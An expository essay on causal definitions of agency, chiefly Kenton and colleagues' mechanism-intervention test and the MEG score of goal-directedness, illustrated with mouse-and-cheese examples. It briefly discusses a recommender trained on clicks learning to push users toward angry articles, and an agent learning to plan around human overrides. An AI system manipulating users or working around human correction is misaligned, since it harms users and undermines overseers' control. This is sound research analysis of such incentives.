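Kenton and colleagues' main example uses the same three squares, but the mouse can't see where the cheese is, and the floor is icy. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D) and ends up in one of the outer squares (X). With probability p = 0.75 it ends up where it meant to go, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The utility U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The object-level graph is the chain D → X → U.

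If the mouse goes right, it can succeed in two ways. It can arrive on the right and find the cheese there, or slip to the left on one of the rare occasions when the cheese is on the left:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Going left succeeds with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, so a mouse that knows the odds goes right. The table shows what happens if the experimenter changes the ice, the placement of the cheese, or both.

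| Chance of moving as intended (p) | Chance of cheese on the right (q) | Success going right | Success going left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

In general, going right has an advantage of (2p − 1)(2q − 1) over going left, so the best choice depends only on whether p and q are on the same side of one half.

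The mechanism of U includes the placement of the cheese, the mechanism of X is the slipperiness of the floor, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's policy. If the mouse learns that q has dropped from 0.9 to 0.1, it changes its policy, so there is an arrow Ũ → D̃. It also changes its policy if it learns that p has dropped from 0.75 to 0.25, so there is an arrow X̃ → D̃. No arrows run the other way, because training the mouse always to go left would not change the ice or the placement of the cheese.

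The last row of the table shows why the experimenter should change one thing at a time. If the ice and the cheese both change, the effects cancel and the mouse still goes right. A small change may also have no effect. With p = 0.6, the mouse still does better by going right, at 0.58 against 0.42. And if the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, no change to the ice gives the mouse a reason to change direction. One failure to respond is therefore weak evidence that an arrow is missing. An arrow exists if the mouse responds to some change in at least one setting of everything else, so to rule it out the experimenter would have to try every change in every setting.

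Influence runs from the choice to the cheese on the object level, but in the opposite direction between their mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues connect this with Scott Garrabrant's description of agents as ways for the future to influence the past. The influence runs through the agent's model of what will happen, so nothing literally travels backwards in time. For the mouse, that model could come from earlier trials.

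An agent doesn't have to respond to every change in its environment. The mouse in the earlier example could see the cheese, and its best policy was to go towards it. That policy remains best whether the coin used to place the cheese is fair or heavily biased, so there is no arrow from the coin's mechanism to the mouse's policy. An experimenter who varied only the coin would find no adaptation and might wrongly conclude that the mouse is a device. Making the mouse slip to the wrong side most of the time would reveal that it does adapt.

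### Separating goals from means

The mouse on ice responds both to how slippery the floor is and to where the cheese is placed, but it cares about the floor only because of the cheese. To test this, Kenton and colleagues use what they call a *structural mechanism intervention*, which changes a variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its object-level causes. For example, the experimenter could hand out cheese by coin toss wherever the mouse ends up, so that U no longer depends on X. Or a conveyor belt could carry the mouse to the right-hand square whichever way it turns, so that X no longer depends on D. Because these are mechanism interventions, the mouse has a chance to learn about them.

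An arrow from W̃ to Ṽ is *terminal* if it meets two conditions:

1. Ṽ can still respond to W̃ after the experimenter has cut off all of W's effects on its children, meaning the variables that W directly influences.
2. Ṽ no longer responds to W̃ once the experimenter has cut off all of V's effects on its own children.

The arrow from the cheese mechanism to the policy is terminal. For the first condition, U has no children to cut, and the mouse still responds to the placement of the cheese. To test the second, the experimenter switches on the conveyor belt, and the mouse gets the cheese 90% of the time whichever way it turns. If the experimenter moves most of the cheese to the left, the mouse gets it 10% of the time, again whichever way it turns. The mouse has no reason to change its policy in either case.

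The arrow from the ice to the policy fails the first condition because the mouse values its position only as a means of getting the cheese. If a coin toss decides whether the mouse gets cheese, both choices succeed half the time however slippery the floor is, so the mouse's policy no longer depends on the ice.

Suppose another mouse likes the right-hand square because it is warm and doesn't care about cheese. In the original setup, both mice go right every time, so a record of their behavior would not distinguish them. The warmth-loving mouse keeps going right when the cheese moves to the left, so there is no arrow from the cheese mechanism to its policy. If the experimenter makes the floor so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose, it starts going left, even when a coin toss decides who gets the cheese. The arrow from the ice to this mouse's policy is therefore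 terminal, and the mouse values its position. The experiments show both whether each mouse has a goal and what that goal is.

The second condition rules out systems that respond to a change for reasons unrelated to the effects of their own actions. Imagine a toy mouse whose steering wheel is connected by a wire to the cheese dispenser. When the dispenser favours the left, the wire turns the wheel left. There is an arrow from the cheese mechanism to the toy's steering rule, so the toy passes the first condition. But the wire still turns the wheel when the toy is on the conveyor belt, where steering has no effect. The arrow is therefore not terminal, and the steering doesn't count as a decision.

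A live mouse could fail the test in the same way as the toy if, out of habit or superstition, it kept turning towards the usual side for cheese while riding the belt. The definition avoids this only by assuming that the mouse changes its behaviour when the consequences of turning change.

### From experiments to a game graph

Kenton and colleagues turn these ideas into two algorithms that run one after the other. The first algorithm takes the results of interventions on all the variables, including mechanisms. For each ordered pair of variables, it holds everything else fixed and changes the first variable to see whether the probabilities for the second change. If they do in at least one setting of the remaining variables, it draws an arrow from the first variable to the second.

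The mouse-on-ice example has three object-level variables and three mechanisms, which makes 30 ordered pairs, and the procedure finds seven arrows. Two form the chain from choice to position to cheese, three connect the mechanisms to their own variables, and two run from the ice and the cheese placement to the policy. While testing the last two, the experimenter also fixes the mouse's move, its position and whether it gets the cheese. This doesn't interfere with the test because it is a post-policy intervention, made after the mouse has chosen its policy.

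The algorithm then labels the arrows between mechanisms by checking the two conditions. It cuts the effects of the first variable on its children and marks the arrow as terminal if the response persists in any setting. Next, it cuts the effects of the second variable on its children and removes the mark if the response persists in any setting.

We can then identify the agents from the terminal arrows. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) classify a variable as a decision if its mechanism has an incoming terminal arrow, a utility if its mechanism has an outgoing one, and a chance variable otherwise. For the mouse on ice, the only terminal arrow runs from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D, so getting the cheese (U) is the utility, the choice of direction (D) is the decision, and the position is a chance variable.

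The second algorithm counts agents by grouping all decisions and utilities connected by a chain of terminal arrows, ignoring the arrows' direction. Each group is one agent. If one mouse makes two moves in a row to reach a piece of cheese, both moves connect to the same utility and belong to one agent. Two mice in separate corridors, each with its own cheese, form two groups and count as two agents.

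For every ordered pair of variables, the procedure as written may have to go through every combination of values for the other variables. With ten binary variables, there are 90 pairs and 256 combinations for each pair, and every further variable doubles the number of combinations. In an online discussion of the paper by Kenton and colleagues, Kenton said he hadn't considered the running time in detail but thought it would grow with the square of the number of variables. That matches the growth in the number of pairs but leaves out the combinations. Faster methods of causal discovery exist, but they need extra assumptions.

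A third algorithm translates in the opposite direction, from a game graph to a mechanised graph. It uses Daphne Koller and Brian Milch's criterion to determine which mechanisms matter to a decision. Roughly, a mechanism matters if knowing it would give the agent information about its utility beyond what its observations and action provide. By this criterion, the ice and the cheese placement both matter to the mouse on ice, but the coin that places the cheese doesn't matter to the mouse that can see the cheese.

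Kenton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, translating a game graph into a mechanised graph and back returns the original. The reverse round trip returns the original only if every mechanism with an incoming arrow from another mechanism also has an incoming terminal arrow. This further condition is needed because a mechanised graph can hold information that a game graph leaves out.

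### Five assumptions and a theorem

The main theorem says that if a system really is a game that satisfies five assumptions, the first two algorithms will recover its game graph exactly, with the right arrows, the right labels and the right division into agents. In plain words, the assumptions are:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's, with at least one decision and one utility in it. This excludes two agents that share a utility, for example.
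2. Whatever mechanism interventions the experimenter makes, every agent responds with the policy that gives it the highest expected utility. It does this for every situation it might face, including ones that never come up, and it takes the other agents' policies into account.
3. When several policies are equally good, an agent always picks the same one, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
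5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way, and can set a variable without causes to any constant value.

The proof's main argument starts with any decision, which by the first assumption affects some utility of the same agent. By the fifth, the experimenter can arrange for one action to give a utility of 1 and another to give 0, with no other influences. For the mouse, this means removing the ice and always putting the cheese on the right. An optimal agent takes the action that gives 1, and switches when the experimenter swaps the two utilities, which shows that there is an arrow from the mechanism of the utility to the policy. If the experimenter then cuts the decision off from its effects, all policies are equally good, and by the third assumption the agent sticks with one of them. The arrow is therefore terminal, and both labels are correct.

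A variable that matters to the agent only as a means can't be labeled a utility. Once the experimenter cuts the variable off from its children, changing its mechanism no longer affects the agent's expected utility, so an optimal agent that never changes its behavior without a reason won't respond.

The theorem is less informative about false alarms, where the algorithms label a non-decision as a decision. The proof rules these out by appealing directly to the fourth assumption, which comes close to assuming the result. Kenton and colleagues defend this assumption as a weak form of the usual independence of mechanisms, and it is plausible for physical processes like the weather. It is less obvious for things that people design. A thermostat counts as adapting if one includes its designers' response to a change in the heater, and in that case Kenton and colleagues accept calling the thermostat,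 together with its creation process, an agent.

The second assumption is the most demanding. No real mouse would reverse its policy exactly when p falls below one half, and very few people would play optimally in every game an experimenter could construct. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, which studies AI through causal models, likewise say that adaptation can help to discover agents in general, but that the criteria are necessary and sufficient only if the agents are "ideal game-theoretic players".

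According to Kenton and colleagues, the procedure will identify a decision even if the agent is well short of optimal, provided four conditions hold. The model must include the utility or a variable on the way to it. This variable must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. Some interventions must change the agent's best policy, and the experimenter must carry them out in a way that lets the agent respond. For example, a mouse that follows the cheese but never learns to account for the ice still has a terminal arrow into its policy, and the procedure still draws the correct game graph. Under these weaker conditions, however, the procedure may also report decisions that aren't there.

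The framework of Hammond and colleagues allows for imperfect agents. It describes each agent by a *rationality relation*, a rule that specifies which policies the agent might choose given the mechanisms it faces. One such rule allows any policy within some margin of the best. Suppose the mouse accepts any policy within 0.5 of the best one. In every row of the table above, the two choices differ by only 0.4, so this mouse could go right every time and never adapt. But if the experimenter removes the ice and always puts the cheese on one side, the gap becomes 1 and the mouse has to respond. A test with strong interventions can therefore detect an agent that a test with weaker ones would miss. The correctness theorem doesn't cover this mouse, because the theorem assumes that agents choose optimally.

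This makes a positive result easier to interpret than a negative one. If a policy changes when its consequences change, and the change disappears when the policy has no effects, that is good evidence that the consequences influence the system's behavior. If the policy stays the same, the system may be a device, or it may be an agent that couldn't learn about the change, wouldn't have gained enough by responding to it, or has a goal that isn't among the model's variables.

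MacDermott and colleagues raise a different objection, which is that the test gives only a yes or no. They think a continuous measure fits better with the view that agency comes in degrees. The Causal Incentives post points out that adaptation can also come in degrees. An experimenter could measure how quickly a system adapts, or how much worse it does after an intervention than before. The mouse in the example succeeds 70% of the time before the cheese moves. If it recovers to only 60% afterwards, it has adapted less effectively than if it had returned to 70%, but the algorithms would produce the same graph in both cases.

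### Changing a mechanism in practice

It is not obvious how to intervene on "the slipperiness of ice" as a variable or observe a policy directly, so Kenton and colleagues use repeated episodes. They suppose that the experimenter puts the mouse in the same three squares again and again, and that it can adjust its policy only between episodes, based on earlier ones. A mechanism intervention is a change that applies in every episode, such as a floor that is always more slippery. To measure the policy, the experimenter waits until the mouse's behaviour has settled, which strictly speaking would take infinitely many episodes, and records how often it goes each way. An object-level intervention changes a single episode after the behaviour has settled, so the mouse has no chance to adapt to it.

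Moving most of the cheese to the left tests for agency only if the mouse has time to adapt. If the experimenter moves it for one day without warning, the mouse goes right as usual and succeeds with probability 0.30. If the cheese stays on the left, the mouse eventually learns to go left and succeeds with probability 0.70.

The experimenter has to wait longer when the two sides have closer success rates. With p = 0.525, going right succeeds 52.5% of the time and going left 47.5%, so the gap is a tenth of what it was, and the mouse needs roughly a hundred times as many trials to discover which side is better. An experimenter who stops too early could easily mistake a slow learner for a device.

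An experimenter can test people faster by telling them what has changed. Kenton and colleagues mention this as one reason their method reliably classifies humans as agents.

In an appendix, they show how an arrow between mechanisms can arise from ordinary learning. Their example is a *bandit algorithm*, a program that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler in front of several slot machines. The program pulls a lever in the first round, and its policy in the second round depends on which lever it pulled and what reward it got. The payout odds influence the first reward, which influences the next policy. If the graph omits the first round's events, this path becomes a direct arrow from the odds in round one to the policy in round two.

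The last step merges the two rounds into a single model with one variable for the odds and one for the policy. Setting the odds now means setting them in both rounds, while observing the policy means observing it in the second round. This produces a terminal arrow from the odds to the policy, and the algorithms correctly label the choice of lever as a decision and the reward as a utility.

This appendix is relevant to an objection by Ryan Carey, one of Hammond's co-authors. He argued that the test works well once someone has neatly divided the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms, but that a physical system doesn't come with such a division. Someone has to decide what counts as a policy, and Carey doubted that there is always an objectively right choice. He thought the definition showed how hard it is to identify agents more than it showed how to identify them. Tom Everitt,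 one of the paper's authors, agreed that the formalism relies on the division, but pointed to the bandit example, where the repeated game provides a natural one because whatever happens anew in each round is object-level and whatever governs all the rounds is a mechanism.

That answer is reasonable for a mouse in a laboratory or a program in a simulator, but it helps less with a system that faces a situation only once, because there are no rounds to compare.

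Roman Leventov raised a related problem in a critique of Kenton and colleagues. In the repeated-episode picture, policies change slowly and only between interactions. But people can change their policy in response to a single event, and others can anticipate that they will. In the graph, this would be an arrow from an object-level variable to a mechanism, and the first algorithm returns an error if it finds one. A modeller can avoid the error by treating the event as something the agent observes, since a policy that takes the whole history as its input never has to change.

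In reply to practical worries in the discussion, Everitt said the work's value is mainly conceptual. He wrote that nobody can yet run an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment, but that it helps to know what experiment would settle the question in principle. The experimenter has to specify how long the system gets to adapt and what means it may use. A person who notices the cold puts on a coat within a minute, and a species may grow thicker fur over many generations. A trained policy that would change only if retrained fails the test if the experimenter rules out retraining.

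## What the adaptation test finds and where it goes wrong

Kenton and colleagues try their algorithms on a series of small examples, all thought experiments. They stipulate how a system responds to interventions, rather than measuring it, and then work out which graph the algorithms would return. These examples can show that the definition gives sensible answers or that someone drew a diagram wrongly, but they cannot show that the test would work on a system nobody already understands.

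The simplest example is a chain in which X causes Y and Y causes Z, with no decisions or goals. No mechanism responds to any other, so the algorithms find no agent and return an ordinary causal network. A test of agency has to pass this case, but the result follows directly from how the chain is set up, so it is less informative than the other examples.

### Two agents inside one learner

Reinforcement learning trains a system through rewards. Many such systems have an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues model a single round. The critic outputs Q, a list with one estimate for each available action. The actor takes an action A, which affects the state of the world S, and S determines the reward R. The actor's utility Y is the critic's estimate for the chosen action. The critic's utility W is −(R − Y)²,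 which is highest when that estimate matches the reward.

In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed to a problem with this kind of system. A plausible hand-drawn diagram treats the critic's output as the only decision and the actor as part of the machinery. Researchers who use causal influence diagrams to study incentives look for paths from a decision to its utility, because a system can have a reason to control whatever lies on such a path. In the hand-drawn diagram, the path from Q to W bypasses both the state and the reward, so the analysis implies that the system isn't trying to influence either. That is plainly wrong for a system trained to get reward.

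A small example shows how the algorithms differ. Suppose going left earns a reward of 1 and going right earns 0. The trained critic outputs (1, 0) and the actor goes left. The experimenter then swaps the rewards by changing how the state depends on the action. If the experimenter keeps the actor going left, the critic lowers its estimate for left to 0, so there is an arrow from the state's mechanism to the critic's policy. If the experimenter fixes the critic's output at (1, 0), the actor keeps going left because its utility is the critic's estimate, which is still 1, so there is no direct arrow from the state's mechanism to the actor's policy. If both can adapt, the critic corrects its estimates (provided the actor sometimes tries going right) and the actor then switches.

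The terminal arrows run from the mechanism of W to the critic's policy and from the mechanism of Y to the actor's policy. Nothing connects these two pairs, so the algorithms report two agents.

This explains what was wrong with the hand-drawn diagram, but it doesn't provide a correct incentive analysis. The path criterion applies to single agents, and Kenton and colleagues say that a version for several agents would have to capture the joint influence of the actor and critic. They also draw a coarser diagram, which they also consider accurate, with a single agent that chooses A to obtain R. The state and reward do lie on the path in that diagram, as one would expect.

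So the number of agents depends on the level of detail. In his critique of the paper by Kenton and colleagues, Roman Leventov modelled a textbook actor-critic algorithm and preferred to treat it as a single agent, with the critic as part of the mechanism that produces the action. In the forum discussion of the paper, Kenton wrote that he expected the presence of agency, but not the number of agents, to stay the same under a coarser choice of variables, and that he had no results on this. In the paper, he and his colleagues are more cautious and allow that the level of detail may affect whether the algorithms discover any agents.

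Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, ask when several agents form one. They count a group as a collective agent when they can successfully predict its behaviour by assuming that its joint actions are rational and goal-directed. They relate the group to its individual members using causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple model faithfully captures a more complex one. They report that this solves the actor-critic puzzle, and they also use it to measure how far different voting mechanisms produce a collective agent. Their criterion is closer to Dennett's predictive success than to adaptation, so it supplements the test of Kenton and colleagues but does not confirm it.

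### A recommender and its model of the user

A content recommender may be able to get more clicks by pushing users towards extreme views, because extreme views make clicks easier to predict. In 2021, Everitt, Carey and colleagues proposed rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. In their diagram, the user begins with an opinion H₁, and the system has a model M of that opinion. The recommendation D changes the opinion to H₂, but the utility U depends only on the recommendation and the model, so no arrow runs from H₂ to U. They concluded that the system had no incentive to change the user's opinion and judged the design safe.

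Kenton and colleagues, including Everitt, point out that this depends on where the predictions come from. Developers commonly fit a user model to past clicks. Suppose people who are shown angry articles develop a taste for them. The click records will contain many clicks on angry articles, the model will predict more such clicks, and training will produce a recommender that supplies angry articles. If angry articles had put people off, the records, predictions and policy would all have been different. In the mechanised graph, this dependence is a path from the mechanism of H₂ to the mechanism of U and then to the recommender's policy.

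The original diagram doesn't show this path, and running the algorithms to the end wouldn't add it. The arrow from the mechanism of H₂ to the mechanism of U is not terminal, so the step that produces the game graph leaves it out. Kenton and colleagues conclude that researchers can trust incentive analysis on a game graph only when no mechanism other than a decision rule depends on another mechanism. They say the example casts doubt on the method and on six papers that applied it.

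The earlier claim of safety could still be correct for a different design. Kenton and colleagues think that Everitt, Carey and colleagues probably meant to compute the predictions in a way that did not depend on how users react to recommendations. Leventov similarly argued that the problematic arrow disappears if a fixed formula turns a user's preferences into predicted clicks. He also argued that M is a mechanism variable misplaced among the object-level ones.

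Kenton and colleagues suggest that the path is a sign that the recommender influences users in a goal-directed way. But a recommender trained on another site's click records would show the same dependence on users' reactions even if nobody ever saw its recommendations. The path is enough to undermine a proof of safety, but not to establish that the system is trying to change anyone's mind.

Another example corrects a diagram of an agent whose actions a human can override. Langlois and Everitt had drawn the agent's policy as an ordinary node with an arrow from the override into it, which could suggest that the agent sees the override before it acts. Kenton and colleagues put the policy among the mechanisms instead, so their graph shows that the agent never observes the override when it decides but its policy depends on how overrides generally work. For instance, an agent trained where humans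 usually reverse a certain move can learn to plan around the reversal.

### Agents merged and agents missed

The correctness theorem's first assumption is about how decisions and utilities divide into agents. Kenton and colleagues give two examples that violate it, and their algorithms return the wrong game graph for both.

One is the *assistance game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. A robot helps a person whose preferences only the person knows. The person makes two decisions, and the robot makes two after watching what the person does. Both receive the same utility. The second algorithm groups all decisions connected to the same utility, so it assigns all four to a single agent.

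Kenton and colleagues think the mechanised graph is correct here and only the grouping is wrong. They suggest that looking for loops among the decision rules might help. If the person's best policy depends on the robot's and the robot's depends on the person's, there are probably two agents, because a single agent that remembered everything it had known and done would not produce such a loop. They leave this for future work.

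The point of an assistance game is that the robot has to find out what the person wants, and a diagram with a single agent leaves out who knows what. Such a diagram would be a poor starting point for asking what happens if the robot gets the person's preferences wrong. Treating a team with one goal as one agent is still reasonable for some purposes.

In the other example, the algorithms miss an agent. Each of two agents makes a choice that affects the other's utility, but the first agent's choice doesn't affect its own utility. A tax office that cares only about revenue could be in this position if audits cost it nothing, the fines go to a different department, and taxpayers file their returns before they know whether they will be audited. A single audit then doesn't raise the office's revenue, but a policy of frequent audits does, because it makes taxpayers more honest.

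The algorithms label the taxpayers as agents but the audits and the revenue as chance variables. The theorem assumes that each agent treats the others' policies as given, in which case the office has no reason to prefer one audit policy to another. The experimental procedure fails for the same reason, because it holds the taxpayers' policy fixed while testing the office, which removes the office's only way of influencing its revenue. Threats and promises also work through other people's expectations, so this gap could matter in practice. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to use their policies in this way.

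### How the choice of variables changes the labels

Even when the assumptions hold, the labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. The blueprint influences the finished thermometer, which influences whether its readings are correct. Three modellers include different parts of this chain.

| Variables in the model | Labelled as decision | Labelled as utility |
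|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | blueprint | correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | thermometer | correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

The first modeller finds that the designer would draw a different blueprint if the temperature scale changed. The second modeller's model has no variable for the blueprint, so the second modeller finds that the change would have produced a different thermometer. The third finds that the designer adapts the blueprint to get a particular kind of thermometer. In general, if a model omits a utility but includes its direct causes, the algorithms label those causes as utilities. If it omits a decision but includes its direct effects, they label those effects as decisions.

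These results don't contradict each other, because the mechanism variables mean different things in the two models. In the model that includes the blueprint, the thermometer's mechanism is the way builders turn blueprints into thermometers. In the model without it, the mechanism is how likely each kind of thermometer is to be built.

All three models correctly show that someone is designing for a purpose. But the second applies the word "decision" to a thermometer, which decides nothing. The label shows that something chose the thermometer for its effects, but it could easily mislead a reader who wants to know whether the thermometer itself is an agent.

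MacDermott, Fox and colleagues accept in *Agency from a causal perspective* that agency is relative to a frame, the set of variables in the model. In their example, Mr Jones waters his lawn with a sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model of the sprinkler and the grass, but he may still be free to walk around his garden. This is harmless as long as everyone knows which question the model is meant to answer, but less so if a developer uses a model that omits a system's goal to claim that the system is not an agent. The test can still detect agency if the model includes a variable on the causal path to that goal, but without one it may detect none.

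Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to include the aspects of the environment that concern them and to be clear about how to measure and change each variable, including its mechanism. This advice is sensible but most useful to someone who already suspects what the system's goal might be. MEG also depends on the choice of variables, so this dependence is not a reason to prefer MEG to the causal test.

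### Are mechanism variables arbitrary?

MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on "Discovering Agents", object that the definition doesn't specify what makes a variable a mechanism. In the example of the mouse that can see the cheese, one can draw the cheese's position as an ordinary event that influences both the mouse's move and its success. One can also draw it as the mechanism of success, since it determines which move succeeds, and let the mouse's policy respond to it. They regard these as essentially the same causal model, yet the algorithm finds an agent only in the version with mechanism variables.

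Kenton and colleagues could answer that the two graphs describe different experiments. In one, the cheese moves between trials and the mouse reacts to what it sees without changing its policy. In the other, the cheese stays on one side for many trials and the mouse's policy adapts. Without this distinction, a thermostat would pass the test because it reacts to its input, even though it doesn't change its rule when someone replaces the heater with an air conditioner.

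In the forum discussion, Everitt answers that a repeated game separates events within a round from the rules that govern all rounds, which supports this reply. But someone still has to decide how long a round is. Suppose a mouse goes to the side where it has found cheese more often, and loses its memory at the end of each month. If a round is one trial, the mouse changes its policy when the cheese moves, so it counts as an agent. If a round is a month, the mouse's policy is the rule that takes it from the month's observations to its next move. That rule stays the same wherever the cheese usually is, so the mouse fails the test.

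The objection therefore succeeds against any claim that the definition identifies agents independently of the observer. It is less of a problem for the test as an experimental procedure, because once an experimenter has fixed the length of a round, others can check whether the policy changes.

Leventov puts the objection more harshly in the discussion of Kenton and colleagues. He considers a mechanism a product of the modeller's imagination if nobody can intervene on it and it can be observed only through the variable it governs. Advising modellers to know how to measure and change every mechanism seems to concede much of this. Modellers can do both in a simulator, because the programmer can rewrite the rules. It is harder with a person's preferences, although Leventov notes that people's reports give some evidence of their preferences apart from their behaviour.

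MacDermott and colleagues also object that the causal method requires some variable in the model to represent the agent's utility. They prefer to treat utilities as mental states that an observer hypothesises and adds to the model. In practice the difference is smaller than it sounds, because the algorithms of Kenton and colleagues identify the utility variable themselves and can often use one of its causes if it is missing.

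### Degrees of adaptation and the lack of experiments

An experimenter can also measure how well a system adapts, which partly answers the complaint that the test gives only a yes or no. One measure in *Agency from a causal perspective* is *worst-case regret*, the largest gap, across a set of interventions, between the best possible performance and the system's own.

A graded version of the test is possible, but the mouse on ice shows that the grade depends on the choice of interventions. In each of the four combinations of ice and cheese considered earlier, the better choice succeeds 70% of the time and the worse one 30%. A mouse that always goes right makes the worse choice in two of the four, so its worst-case regret is 0.4. A mouse that follows the cheese but ignores the ice also makes the worse choice in two of the four and has the same worst-case regret, even though only this mouse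 adapts to anything. If the experimenter moves only the cheese, the second mouse's regret falls to zero while the first's stays at 0.4.

The objection that the procedure is impractical is harder to answer. Kenton suggested using fewer variables when the procedure requires too much computation, but this could change how many agents it finds and which labels it assigns. Everitt, who sees the work's value as mainly conceptual, wrote that whether practical algorithms exist is "almost irrelevant". When a commenter replied that the paper repeatedly mentions empirical data and real systems, Everitt conceded that he had put it slightly too strongly. The journal abstract, reprinted in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, is more guarded than the preprint's, stating that the algorithm discovers the presence of agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

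No one seems to have published a run of the full procedure on measured data yet, whether from a real system or a simulated one. This is a little surprising, because the paper recommends software simulations, where experiments are easy to run. A bandit algorithm playing the three-square game would need only six variables, and the programmer could directly change every rule except the learned policy. Such a run would show how often slow or imperfect learning causes the procedure to miss an agent, though it wouldn't settle the dispute over mechanism variables.

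MacDermott and colleagues, who ran MEG in a simulated environment, present its ease of use as an advantage. They acknowledge that its main drawback is one the adaptation test was designed to avoid, namely that a goal may predict a system's behaviour well under the conditions in which it was measured but badly once those conditions change. They suggest that measuring MEG under interventions might solve this, but leave that to future work.

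## Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

To calculate MEG, an observer proposes a goal, works out how a system with that goal would behave, and measures how much better this predicts the actual behaviour than a random guess does. MEG does not depend on how the system responds when its surroundings change. MacDermott and colleagues call a decision variable goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimising this utility" predicts the variable's probabilities well. Quantifying this requires a measure of predictive success and a rule for what a goal predicts about a system that may pursue it badly.

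### Entropy and cross-entropy

If an observer gives an event the probability q and the event happens, the observer's surprise is −ln q. This is zero for an event the observer was certain of, and large for one that seemed nearly impossible. *Entropy* is the average surprise of an observer who knows the true probabilities. For a mouse that tosses a fair coin between left and right, it is ln 2, or about 0.69. For a mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, it is

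−(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50

*Cross-entropy* is the average surprise of an observer whose probabilities may be wrong. An observer who expects the same mouse to go to the cheese with probability 0.9 has an average surprise of 0.54. If the observer expects it with probability 0.99, the average rises to 0.93, which is worse than assuming a coin toss, because the rare wrong turns are so surprising. The average is lowest when the observer's probabilities are the true ones.

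MEG reverses the sign of this quantity, giving the expected log probability, so higher scores are better. The best possible prediction of this mouse's behaviour scores −0.50, and a coin toss scores −0.69.

### From a goal to a prediction

A goal by itself predicts only what a perfect agent would do. Orseau and colleagues allow for mistakes by assuming the agent errs with some probability ε. MacDermott and colleagues instead use the principle of maximum entropy, which Edwin Jaynes set out in 1957. The principle is to choose the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what one knows, because any other choice adds an assumption.

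Here the observer knows how well the system does. For each attainable expected utility, the observer finds the most random policy that attains it. These policies are the goal's predictions of behaviour at every level of competence, from the worst attainable to the best.

Suppose cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. A mouse with an expected utility of 0.6 gets the cheese 80% of the time, but many policies achieve this. The mouse could go towards the cheese with probability 0.8 on either side, or it could always go to cheese on the left and go to cheese on the right with probability 0.6. The first is the maximum entropy policy, with an average entropy of 0.50. The second has an average entropy of only 0.34 because it treats the two sides differently, which the goal "get the cheese" doesn't require.

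For a single decision, these policies always have the form

π(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

where s is what the system observes, d is its action, and β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely. As β grows, the policy concentrates on the best action, and negative values favour worse ones. The mouse's probability of going to the cheese is e^β / (e^β + e^−β). Setting this to 0.8 gives e^(2β) = 4, so β = ln 2. (That this is also the entropy of a coin toss is a coincidence.)

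The score is the expected log probability under the best of these policies, minus the score of a uniform guess:

MEG_U(π) = max_π′ E_π [ Σ_D ( ln π′(D | observations) − ln(1/|D|) ) ]

Here π is the observed policy, π′ ranges over the maximum entropy policies, the sum runs over the system's decisions, and |D| is the number of options at a decision. For the mouse, the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is best predicted by letting β go to infinity, and its score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

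| Mouse's policy | Gets the cheese | Best β | MEG for cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always towards the cheese | 100% | ∞ | 0.69 |
| Towards it with probability 0.9 | 90% | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Towards it with probability 0.8 | 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Towards it with probability 0.6 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Always left | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Away from it with probability 0.8 | 20% | −0.69 | 0.19 |
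| Always away from it | 0% | −∞ | 0.69 |

The scores rise slowly at first and then steeply. The 0.8 mouse gets 60% of the perfect mouse's utility but only 28% of its score.

The mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but the goal of getting the cheese doesn't help predict its behaviour. It gets the cheese half the time, and the most random policy with the same success rate is to choose a direction by coin toss. MEG therefore counts only regularity that the proposed goal accounts for.

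### Why the entropy is "causal"

The entropy of a system's actions can be measured in more than one way when the system makes several decisions. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) introduced the principle of maximising *causal entropy*, an existing measure that adds up the entropy of each action given only what the system could have observed by then. Conditioning on the whole sequence of states instead can make actions look less uncertain than they were, because later states contain information about earlier actions. For example, a mouse that is in the right-hand square at noon probably turned right shortly before.

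Another alternative is the entropy of the whole trajectory, including both states and actions. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows that maximising this quantity favours actions with uncertain outcomes. Suppose a mouse has no preference between a firm path, which leads to one square, and an icy path, which leads to either of two squares with equal probability. Maximising trajectory entropy makes the modelled mouse take the icy path with probability 2/3, because the ice adds randomness. Maximising causal entropy gives the two paths equal probability. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends the principle to games with very large populations, again with each action depending only on the past.

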